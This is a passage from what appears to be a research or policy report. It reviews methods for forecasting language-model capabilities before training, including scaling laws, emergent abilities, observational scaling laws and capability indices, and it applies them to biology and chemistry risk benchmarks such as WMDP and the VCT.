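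Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the same experiments task by task. They found that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to fit, and they sorted the other 28 into five kinds. On some tasks, models got worse as their loss improved (inverse scaling), and on others the trend changed direction (nonmonotonic). Some scores improved but scattered too widely to be of much use (noisy), and some had no visible relationship with loss (trendless). On the remaining tasks, scores stayed flat and then rose steeply (breakthrough).

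None of the models behind the 39% figure had more than 6.9 billion weights, and some tasks may have looked trendless simply because all the models were too weak for them. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many biology tests a leading developer could forecast today. A developer whose current model already does fairly well on a test can forecast later results on it more easily. But for a task that its best model cannot yet do, such as some of those that would define CB-2, the developer faces much the same problem as a researcher with a very small model and a very hard test.

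The relationship between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama. They measured each model's loss on C4, which consists of web pages, and on computer code in 100 programming languages. One task was HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage. With loss measured on web pages, both groups of models followed the same curve. With loss measured on code, the models trained on C4 appeared far better at the task than RedPajama models with the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models appeared better with one measure of loss and the C4 models with the other.

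The same problem limits the use of OpenAI's loss curve, which the company measured on its own code. A developer could measure loss on biology papers instead, but would still have to show that it predicts laboratory skill better than loss on code does.

Two research teams can get different curves relating loss to task performance, even with the same task and the same validation text. Of ten tasks that two projects had both used, Lourie and colleagues show three on which the trends differed. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores changed direction as loss fell, while the other's followed a clean curve. The projects differed in the number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's trend disappeared because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer should therefore check a downstream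 scaling law on its own models rather than borrow one from a published paper.

Better experiments may remove some of the irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that small models are unusually sensitive to their training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see even the scaling law for loss. With 64 combinations they saw a rough curve, and with 256 an accurate one. The search was practical because the models they used for fitting had only 4 to 34 million weights. They still warn that small errors add up in extrapolation.

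They also rely on an earlier finding, by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, that models trained on the same data have the same abilities whenever they have the same perplexity, regardless of size or architecture. If this holds generally, loss determines ability within one developer's pre-training recipe, but the developer still can't tell which abilities a model will have at a loss it has never reached. The finding also applies only when the data are the same. Berti and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models trained on different types of text had equal perplexity but very different emergent abilities. Post-training can cause a similar difference, as it did between GPT-4o and o1.

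### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to extrapolate

Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to score, but their scores aren't the easiest to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. It follows the calculation of a score step by step, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

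On a multiple-choice question, a model assigns a probability to the correct answer out of all the text it might write. This probability rises fairly regularly with compute. The testing software then discards everything except the listed choices and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. It marks the model's answer as right if the correct choice has the highest probability.

The second and third steps also depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a question has four choices and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.4. The model is scored as right if it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong answer 0.2, but as wrong if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong answer. So even a perfect forecast of the correct answer's probability isn't enough to predict the score.

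One study used a benchmark of difficult school science questions and calculated, for each question, how closely the result followed compute across a family of models. With the logarithm of the correct answer's raw probability, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Restricting the probabilities to the listed choices lowered that share to about 40%, and scoring each answer as simply right or wrong lowered it further. The Brier score, a smoother measure based on the squared errors of the probabilities, did not restore the correlations, which counts against the idea that a smoother metric is always enough to make performance predictable.

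Asking more questions doesn't fully solve the problem. Shifts of probability from one wrong answer to another can change the score, and they may not cancel across questions the way random measurement errors tend to in a large sample. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate curve for every wrong answer to every question. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as models grow, but that for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. It is unclear whether anyone can extrapolate such curves.

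A developer could avoid the difficulty by forecasting the raw probability the model assigns to correct answers in biology. The curve would be smoother, but the developer would then have to convert the result into a test score, or directly into uplift, because no one has set a capability threshold in terms of raw probability.

### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

Performance is hardest to predict on a task where every existing model still scores no better than chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models would start to succeed at such tasks. They found that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on examples of the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. They could therefore measure how the point at which models start to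 succeed shifts with the number of examples, and extrapolate to models with no fine-tuning.

They described the jump with a simple bent line:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here L is the model's loss and B is roughly the accuracy of guessing. As long as L is above E, accuracy stays at B. Once the loss falls below E, accuracy rises with slope A. The position of the bend depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

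E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when an ordinary model will acquire the ability, they set D to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt.

They fitted the curves to snapshots of a model with 3 billion weights and checked the predictions on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss at the bend was within 0.1 of the true value. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the method works. On MMLU, they could predict the jump using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the jump required. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 1.9 on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical.

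These results are encouraging, because extrapolating the unmodified models' scores would have predicted nothing. But an error of 0.1 in loss is not small. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to the harder APPS programming benchmark, using Meta's LLaMA 2 models, they predicted that performance would jump at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest model. Reaching that loss would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, compared with the largest model's 70 billion. Nobody has been able to check the prediction, because that would require larger models of the same series trained on the same data.

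This method also gives a short lead, which at best was smaller than even Anthropic's old sixfold margin. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming results had a thousandfold lead, though only on problems that smaller models could sometimes solve.

To forecast weapons capability by fine-tuning, the developer would need training examples of the dangerous task, often a few hundred, and would deliberately produce models that were better at it. The developer could train on a harmless substitute instead, such as ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, but would then have to assume that both abilities appear at the same loss. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to be less effective when a task combines many different skills, as an AI agent's work does. Helping a team take a new biological or chemical agent from design to deployment would surely be such a task.

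### The part played by chance

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the data. They found that otherwise identical training runs can produce models with quite different capabilities, whereas all the forecasts so far assume that the models would be equally capable.

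In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models at each size, using different random seeds. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had largely failed. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might see performance rise smoothly or jump suddenly, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule had not created them.

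Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in real language models. Training many from scratch would have been too expensive, so they took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, randomised part of its final layers and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text was MMLU questions, some models scored close to zero because they could not answer in the right format, while others scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. A model three times the size reliably reached at least that level with the same mixture. The loss on the training text, however, varied smoothly around a single value. The experiment mostly tested whether models had learned the answer format, so it is only weak evidence about scientific knowledge.

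If a weapons-relevant skill behaved in this way, a single predicted score would be misleading. Suppose a planned model has a 30% chance of acquiring the skill and scoring 80, and a 70% chance of not acquiring it and scoring 10. The average forecast is 31, which the model will almost certainly not score. The standard deviation is 32 points, but a normal curve with that average and spread would describe the two possible outcomes poorly. The developer should report the chance that the model acquires the skill and its likely score if it does.

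Chance variation could also provide a warning. In the addition experiment, a few runs succeeded at model sizes well below those at which most did. A developer could therefore train many small models and look for a rare success. If each has a 5% chance of acquiring the skill, training 45 gives a 90% chance that at least one will. If each uses a thousandth of the main run's compute, all 45 together use 4.5% of it. The method fails if the small models are all below the minimum size the skill requires.

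*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten versions of each size trained from different seeds. Some of the small models never learned the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence, but all ten did at 160 million weights and at 410 million. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in training for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

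The researchers traced the change to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied certain attention patterns from a snapshot that had the ability into the previous snapshot, the earlier one gained most of the ability at once. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the suspected cause and saw the effect. It also shows how a developer could find almost no sign of an ability in one snapshot, then find the ability in another taken shortly afterward.

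### Warning signs inside a network

If an ability depends on some internal structure, a developer might be able to forecast the ability by watching for a part of that structure that forms earlier. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) did this for induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of a sequence and copy what came after it. Before models can do induction, they develop a component that attends to the previous token.

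Howe trained 30 small models with different seeds on an artificial language and recorded when each change occurred. The timing of the first change predicted the order in which the models would acquire induction almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning, so in practice it detected induction as it appeared.

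Howe also fixed the rule in advance and tested it on new models. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 models with a different design, and in 9 of 10 trained on a different language. When Howe changed the learning rate or the number of examples processed at a time, the number of steps between the early sign and induction changed too. A rule stated as a ratio was more reliable, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the number of steps at which the early sign appeared.

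The simple rule's main weakness is false alarms. Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Howe removed the false alarms by requiring a small improvement in behaviour as well as the internal sign. But Howe could design this check only because researchers already understand how induction works, and nobody knows of a comparable early sign for skill in virology.

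The method works during a run, so it cannot support a decision not to start one. It might still let a developer stop before the ability appears, so that there are never weights with that ability to steal. Howe also cites a formula by Aoyama and Wilcox that uses the training settings and simple statistics of the text, all known before training, to predict when induction will form. The formula gives the same prediction for every seed, and it too covers only induction.

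### Distance from a frontier run

The experiments used far less compute than a leading developer uses now. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so that figure is a rough upper limit for comparison. The table estimates compute as six operations per weight per token, except in the first two rows, which use published figures.

| Work | Largest relevant model | Training compute | Factor below 10²⁶ |
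|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | PaLM, 540 billion weights | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 40 |
| Snell and colleagues | First model past the MMLU jump | 5 × 10²² | 2,000 |
| Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) | OLMo, 7 billion weights | 1 × 10²³ | 1,000 |
| Gadre and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 17,500 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Pythia, 410 million weights | 7 × 10²⁰ | 140,000 |

The 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues used the models in the fourth row, along with others of up to 1 billion weights. The experiments on seeds by Zhao and colleagues are harder to place in the table because they restarted part of an existing model, but the larger model had only 1.5 billion weights. Howe's two-layer models were small enough that the whole project needed only one consumer graphics card.

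A method that works on small models can still be useful at the frontier if its accuracy depends on the ratio in scale between the models used for fitting and the model being predicted. A leading developer could apply the fine-tuning method to its own latest model. If the lead were again about fourfold, the developer could forecast a run with three times that model's compute before starting it. For a run with ten times the compute, the latest model would be too weak. The developer would have to start the run, use about a quarter of the planned compute and then fine-tune a snapshot, which would already be two and a half times the scale of its last model.

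## Predicting an unbuilt model from the scores of existing ones

An observational scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's result on one test from its results on others. It is fitted to the benchmark scores of finished models from many developers. These scores are mostly public and exist for hundreds of models, so a government could fit such a formula without training anything. Small training runs and snapshots are expensive, and usually only the developer can use them.

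*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced the method and showed that it works well for existing models. An unbuilt model has no scores to put into the formula, so the forecaster has to predict them first.

### From a table of scores to a formula

The method starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues made one for 77 pre-trained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at different sizes with the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama 2. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

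The columns of such a table contain much of the same information, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the rest. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first of these components accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three together for about 97%, so three numbers can replace a model's eight scores with little loss of information. The first component is roughly an average of all the tests, so Ruan and colleagues call it general capability. The second gives extra weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming.

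Within a family, each component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

S is the model's value on the component and C is its training compute. The constant θ is the gain from extra compute and ν is the family's starting level, and both differ between families. A family with better data or training methods reaches the same S with less compute, so a single line through all the families would fit badly. For the first component, each family's own line explained more than 90% of the variation within that family.

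The last step links the components to the task of interest. If p is the model's score on that task, as a share between 0 and 1, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. This logistic link produces an S-shaped curve, on which the score rises slowly near 0%, fastest around 50% and slowly again near 100%. The forecaster fits one curve for all model families, estimating α and the three β values from models already scored on the test. Entering the components of an untested model then gives its predicted score.

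Substituting the first formula into the second gives an ordinary downstream scaling law for each model family, in which the log-odds of the score rise linearly with log C. But a single family usually has only three to five models, too few to show the shape of a steep curve. With dozens of models from different families, some are likely to fall on the steep part.

### Tests on stronger models

To check the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: subtracting three-digit numbers, multiplying two-digit numbers, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With this many models, the apparent jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Scores only slightly better than chance were often enough to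 predict where the scores of stronger models would rise sharply. Predictions from training compute alone were much less accurate.

The researchers made the arithmetic tasks harder to predict by lowering the compute limit for the fitted models to a quarter of its usual value and removing the school mathematics benchmark from the table. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights. The predictions for the emergent tasks remained accurate. This is better evidence than a check on old data, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit models that had not come out.

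The researchers also tested their method on AI agents. They predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on a benchmark called AgentBench, and of GPT-4 on another called AgentBoard, using models that had scored at least 10 points lower. The predictions were accurate on both benchmarks, but each had only one or two held-out models, so the result could partly be luck. Programming had a large fitted weight on both benchmarks, and the forecasts might have been much worse without a programming test in the table. None of the eight columns in the main table is as close to virology laboratory work as programming is to an agent's tasks.

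Ruan and colleagues could also predict the gains that stronger models would get from two prompting techniques. In one, the model writes out its reasoning. In the other, it answers several times and gives the most common answer. They did not test fine-tuning or the heavier use of compute while answering that became much more important soon afterwards with reasoning models such as o1.

### The missing scores

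Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's agent scores from its own results on seven ordinary benchmarks. In July 2024 they added a clarification to their paper that their predictions come from benchmark scores, not training compute. An untrained model has no benchmark scores, so the method has no data from which to predict its results. The method is still useful for a model that has just finished training, because a developer could run a few cheap tests, predict the result of an expensive one and decide whether to pay for it.

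A forecaster can use the family's straight line to estimate the missing components from the planned compute. But like a scaling law for loss, the line holds for only one recipe. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out that it will therefore underestimate future scores as recipes improve. A new family has no line until the developer has trained and tested some of its smaller models.

The other option is to plot the general capability of the best models against their release dates and extend the trend to the new model's expected release date. Release date is a proxy for the usual growth in compute and improvement in methods. It is also public, whereas the training compute of most leading models is not.

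In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) measures how much less accurate predictions are when a model has no benchmark scores. Zhu took 96 versions of leading models, all scored on the same 12 benchmarks, and tried to predict their results on four of them, which imitate paid professional work or require tools. Release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation between models, with a typical error of 0.74 standard deviations. A simple average of each model's scores on the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If models' scores on a biology test had a standard deviation of 15 points, errors of these sizes would be about 11 points for an unbuilt model and 7 points for a finished one.

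### Six methods, checked on past models

Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting the scores of the best models. Each method starts from either training compute or release date. It then predicts the benchmark score directly, or predicts a measure of general capability first and the score from that. The measure is either Ruan's first component or the Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and pick the one they prefer.

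The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and instruction following. The researchers sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They predicted the scores of each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They counted errors only for models at the frontier, meaning that no model with an earlier date or less compute had done better. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) in percentage points.

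| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Using a measure of general capability as an intermediate step improved forecasts based on release date. It made forecasts based on compute slightly more accurate in one case and much less accurate in the other. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few models were at the frontier. Some test periods were as short as two months, so the backtest gives little information about accuracy over longer periods. Someone deciding whether to start a large training run would usually need to forecast further ahead, where the errors would probably be larger.

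Pimpale and colleagues also tested the last step alone by predicting benchmark scores from known values of each capability measure. Across all the models, the typical error was 6.8 points with the first component and 8.0 with the Chatbot Arena rating. A forecaster who predicted general capability perfectly should therefore still expect to miss an individual benchmark score by several points.

The paper then used a model's release date and Chatbot Arena rating to forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. One was SWE-Bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix real problems in software projects. The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% with little elicitation and 87% with the best available elicitation. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was still close to the best published result in January. The higher forecast was therefore about 6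 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the backtest.

This is a good result for a forecast about a year ahead, but the two forecasts were 33 points apart, and the difference came entirely from elicitation. At the time of the forecast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the paper's own simple setup and 62% with the best public one. A forecaster who predicted general capability perfectly but assumed the wrong amount of elicitation would have been off by much more than 6 points.

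Forecasts of when models would reach a given level were less precise. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. An interval that wide would barely help a developer choose which training run to stop.

A forecast based on release date is also little help in deciding whether to halt or change a particular training run. If a developer is choosing between two runs that would finish on the same day, one with ten times the compute of the other, the forecast gives both models the same score, so the developer can't use it to judge whether the smaller run would be safer. Postponing either run by a year would raise its predicted score. The forecast describes what the leading model on a given date will probably be like, which is useful for preparing safeguards across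 the industry.

### Two capability indices

Most benchmarks are informative for only a few years before the best models score close to 100%. To follow general capability for longer, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale, using a formula borrowed from educational testing:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

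The method assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Software adjusts these values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The first version of the method used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

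The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this method. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that every other model has an interval showing the uncertainty in its position. It also compares two equally difficult benchmarks with different slopes. When a model goes from 140 to 150 on the index, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on one and from 25% to 72% on the other. A forecaster therefore needs to know the slope of the biology test as well as the future model's general capability.

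Ho and colleagues did not give their software any dates or compute figures, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method. On their original scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also checked what someone extending the trend in September 2024 would have predicted, deliberately choosing that date as the worst one for the method. The forecast for the next year was slightly too low, probably because reasoning models arrived just then.

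Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from compute using three generations of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. The slopes imply that ten times the compute added about 0.41 units for the first Llama family, 0.46 for Llama 2 and 0.28 for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They attributed the rest of frontier progress to better methods, which added 0.30, 0.26 or 0.40 units a year, depending on which family's slope they used.

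For a run with ten times the compute of last year's best model and a year's worth of better methods, the errors nearly cancel, and the totals are 0.71, 0.72 and 0.68 units. For a run with ten times the compute but the same methods, the errors don't cancel, and the forecast ranges from 0.28 to 0.46 units. This may partly explain why release date did so well in the backtest, since most leading models follow the usual trend in both compute and methods. A run large enough for someone to consider halting it may well depart from that trend.

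SecureBio applied the same method to biology. In a June 17, 2026 post, it announced a Bio Capabilities Index as part of a public dashboard of its test results. The dashboard has scores from more than three years and nine companies, on over a dozen measures, including the VCT and newer tests of agents. SecureBio runs every model the same way, which avoids one source of noise in Epoch AI's data, where many scores come from other organisations. Such an index could show a trend in biology after individual tests have saturated.

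SecureBio's announcement does not report a backtest of the index. The backtests by Ruan, Pimpale and Ho and their colleagues all used general benchmarks. The one closest to weapons-relevant biology was probably GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that was one of six benchmarks in Pimpale's comparison. The typical errors of 8 to 12 points are therefore only a rough guide to how accurate these methods would be for virology.

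A forecaster using the index also needs to know how biology capability moves relative to general capability. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software, mathematics and cybersecurity, and it had to add 34 cybersecurity benchmarks because its general collection had almost none. But according to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales these indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether a field is progressing faster or slower than general capability over the long term. If a biology index were scaled this way, a forecaster would have to go back to the individual test scores to find out.

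The other problem is refusals. In a report on a pre-release OpenAI model, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two of its biology tests, though they did very well on those they answered. If a model refuses half the questions and gets 60% of the others right, its raw score is 30%. Fitting the index to raw scores would make a model that refuses more often look less capable, and a forecast of what the next model's weights could do would start too low.

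### An illustrative forecast

The logistic formula can convert a forecast of general capability into a forecast of a biology test score. Suppose one step of general capability, such as the gain from one generation of models to the next, raised the score on a biology test from 22% to 44%, and the next model will be another equal step ahead. These figures are invented, although 22% is also the average expert score on the VCT, which leading models have already exceeded.

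A score of 22% has log-odds of log(0.22 / 0.78), or −1.27. A score of 44% has log-odds of −0.24, an increase of 1.02. Adding 1.02 again gives 0.78, which converts back to a score of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.78)), or about 69%.

An error of 30% in the predicted size of the next step is quite plausible. In the Llama estimates, Llama 3.1 gained about 29% less from extra compute than the average of the three families.

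| Size of the second step | Log-odds of the new score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% smaller than the first | 0.48 | 62% |
| Equal to the first | 0.78 | 69% |
| 30% larger than the first | 1.09 | 75% |

A large error in the estimate of general capability moves the predicted score by only 6 or 7 points. A straight line through the two earlier scores would have given 66%, so the choice of curve also makes little difference here.

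The range from 62% to 75% is still too narrow, because it assumes that the biology score will fall exactly on the curve. If 30% is the standard error of the step, it contributes about 6.6 points of error to the score. Pimpale's backtest suggests another 6.8 points of scatter between a known capability and an individual score. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 9.5 points, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 50% to 87%. With that interval, a forecaster could say that the model will probably beat its predecessor, but not by how much.

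Forecasts are far less reliable when current models score close to zero, as they may on tests of the abilities that define CB-2. Suppose a test has 200 questions that require a written answer, and the older model gets 2 right (1%) while the newer one gets 6 right (3%). Three more steps of the same size in log-odds would take the score to about 47%. But if the older model had happened to get 4 questions right, the forecast would be about 10%, and if it had got only 1 right, the forecast would be about 88%.

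Ho and colleagues noticed in their own data that when few models do well on a new benchmark, most of the scores lie on the flat part of the curve. They think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks, which would make a forecast for a hard new biology test too low.

Equal steps on the Epoch index also may not represent equal gains in capability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the difference between 85 and 100 isn't necessarily the same amount of intelligence as the difference between 115 and 130. The modelling assumptions determine which steps count as equal. This matters less for a forecast, provided that the steps predict scores well, than for reading a step as a fixed amount of extra help to a person trying to make a weapon.

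### Whether general capability carries over to weapons-relevant tasks

The worked example assumes that biology scores will continue to rise with general capability. A good deal of evidence indicates that one factor explains most differences between models. In Zhu's data, every pair of the 12 benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. Many laboratory problems require careful reading, reasoning and planning, so a model that improved greatly at all three would very likely improve at biology too.

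Some of the correlation, though, exists only because newer or larger models are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain. Zhu made a similar adjustment for release date, and the first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval that includes no fall at all.

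If a model is trained in the usual way, it hardly matters for the forecast whether biology scores improve because of general capability or because both improve over time. The difference matters when training is unusual. For example, a developer might spend an entire increase in compute on programming tasks and raise the model's average score considerably without teaching it any biology. Ho and colleagues found a mild form of this specialisation. Claude models did better than expected from their general capability on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images, while Gemini models did better than expected on the image benchmark.

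*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) analysed 285 models on 12 benchmarks and found that the results were better described by four underlying skills than by one. It identified the four as mathematics, following instructions, common sense and logical reasoning. On logarithmic scales, mathematical skill rose nearly twice as fast with the amount of training text as with model size, while common sense rose about twice as fast with model size as with text. Two runs with the same compute can therefore produce models with different strengths, depending on how the developer divides the compute between a larger model and more text, and no one knows which division would favour skill in virology.

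Cai and colleagues also calculated 95% prediction intervals for models left out of the fit, and nearly all the intervals contained the real score. A decision about a halt requires this kind of result, because it shows that the stated uncertainty was about right. But these forecasts had two advantages that a forecast for a new recipe would lack: the data included smaller versions of every held-out model, and the researchers treated fine-tuned models as separate families because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict.

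The intervals were narrow for most benchmarks but wide for GPQA, the science test, and for one test of reasoning about stories. Most of the width came from scatter in the scores rather than uncertainty about the fitted formula, so adding more models to the data would not narrow the intervals much. If virology tests behave like GPQA, forecasts for them will remain imprecise even with more data.

An average over tasks can also hide a few very bad forecasts. Kearns tested Ruan's method by removing each of the 19 tasks in turn, extracting the components from the others, and predicting the top fifth of scores on the removed task from its remaining scores. On Kearns's transformed scale, the average squared error was 1.5, compared with 3.6 for predictions from model size alone. The median was 0.7, but the error was 5.5 for a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth and 10.1 for a task about working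 out when a person was free. Scores on the logic puzzle were only weakly related to model size, so a forecaster might have suspected that the prediction would be poor. Kearns also developed an alternative that separates model size from the underlying skills. Its average error was 1.2, but the improvement over Ruan's method was not statistically significant.

Zhu addressed the same question for the four benchmarks of practical work, and fixed the hypotheses before looking at the data. These benchmarks did not form a separate factor by the usual statistical rule. Using three factors instead of one average still improved the predictions slightly, raising the explained variation from 77% to 81%, but the advantage disappeared with prediction software that uses decision trees. So a single general index provides most of the predictive power, and extra factors may add a little. That is encouraging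 for a developer with a finished model. Practical work is probably a better comparison for laboratory troubleshooting than school mathematics is, although none of Zhu's benchmarks involved weapons-relevant biology.

Researchers could test this directly with SecureBio's scores by fitting the curve to models released before a certain date and predicting the biology results of later ones. If they predicted from the later models' general scores, the errors would show how closely biology results follow general capability. The errors from predicting again with only compute and release dates would show how accurate a forecast could have been before anyone had trained the models.

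## How biology and chemistry scores have risen with model size and over time

Forecasting a biology or chemistry score requires extending a record of past scores, and some records are much better than others. Dozens of models of many sizes have been scored on the multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, but the best models' scores have little room left to rise. Tests of practical laboratory skill are harder, and scores on them have risen less regularly. For chemistry, nearly all the evidence comes from one multiple-choice test.

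### What the tests ask

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures background knowledge useful for weapons work but leaves out the most sensitive material. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models on the biology and chemistry parts and gives experts' scores for comparison. Each expert score comes from only two people, who had no reference materials.

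ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research. In each ProtocolQA question, the model reads a published laboratory procedure with a deliberate error added and chooses the change that would fix it (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*). BioLP-Bench also uses procedures with errors, but the model has to find the error without answer choices, and a second model grades its written answer.

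Many of the VCT's questions include an image. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no others. A random guess on a question with six statements would succeed about once in 64 attempts.

SecureBio has built two more tests with the same design, one for general molecular biology (MBCT) and one for work with human pathogens of particular concern (HPCT). Its World-Class Biology test (WCB) requires written answers to questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. In the table, the high scores on the first four tests come from Shanghai AI Lab. The other high scores come from SecureBio's (2026) pre-release testing of GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

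| Test | Questions | Expert reference | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | 60.5% | 87.7% (o4-mini, 2025) |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | 43.3% | 79.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2025) |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 79% | 76.9% (DeepSeek-R1, 2025) |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | 38.4% | 45.1% (o4-mini, 2025) |
| VCT | 322 | about 22% | about 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | about 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |
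| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5, 2026) |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026) |

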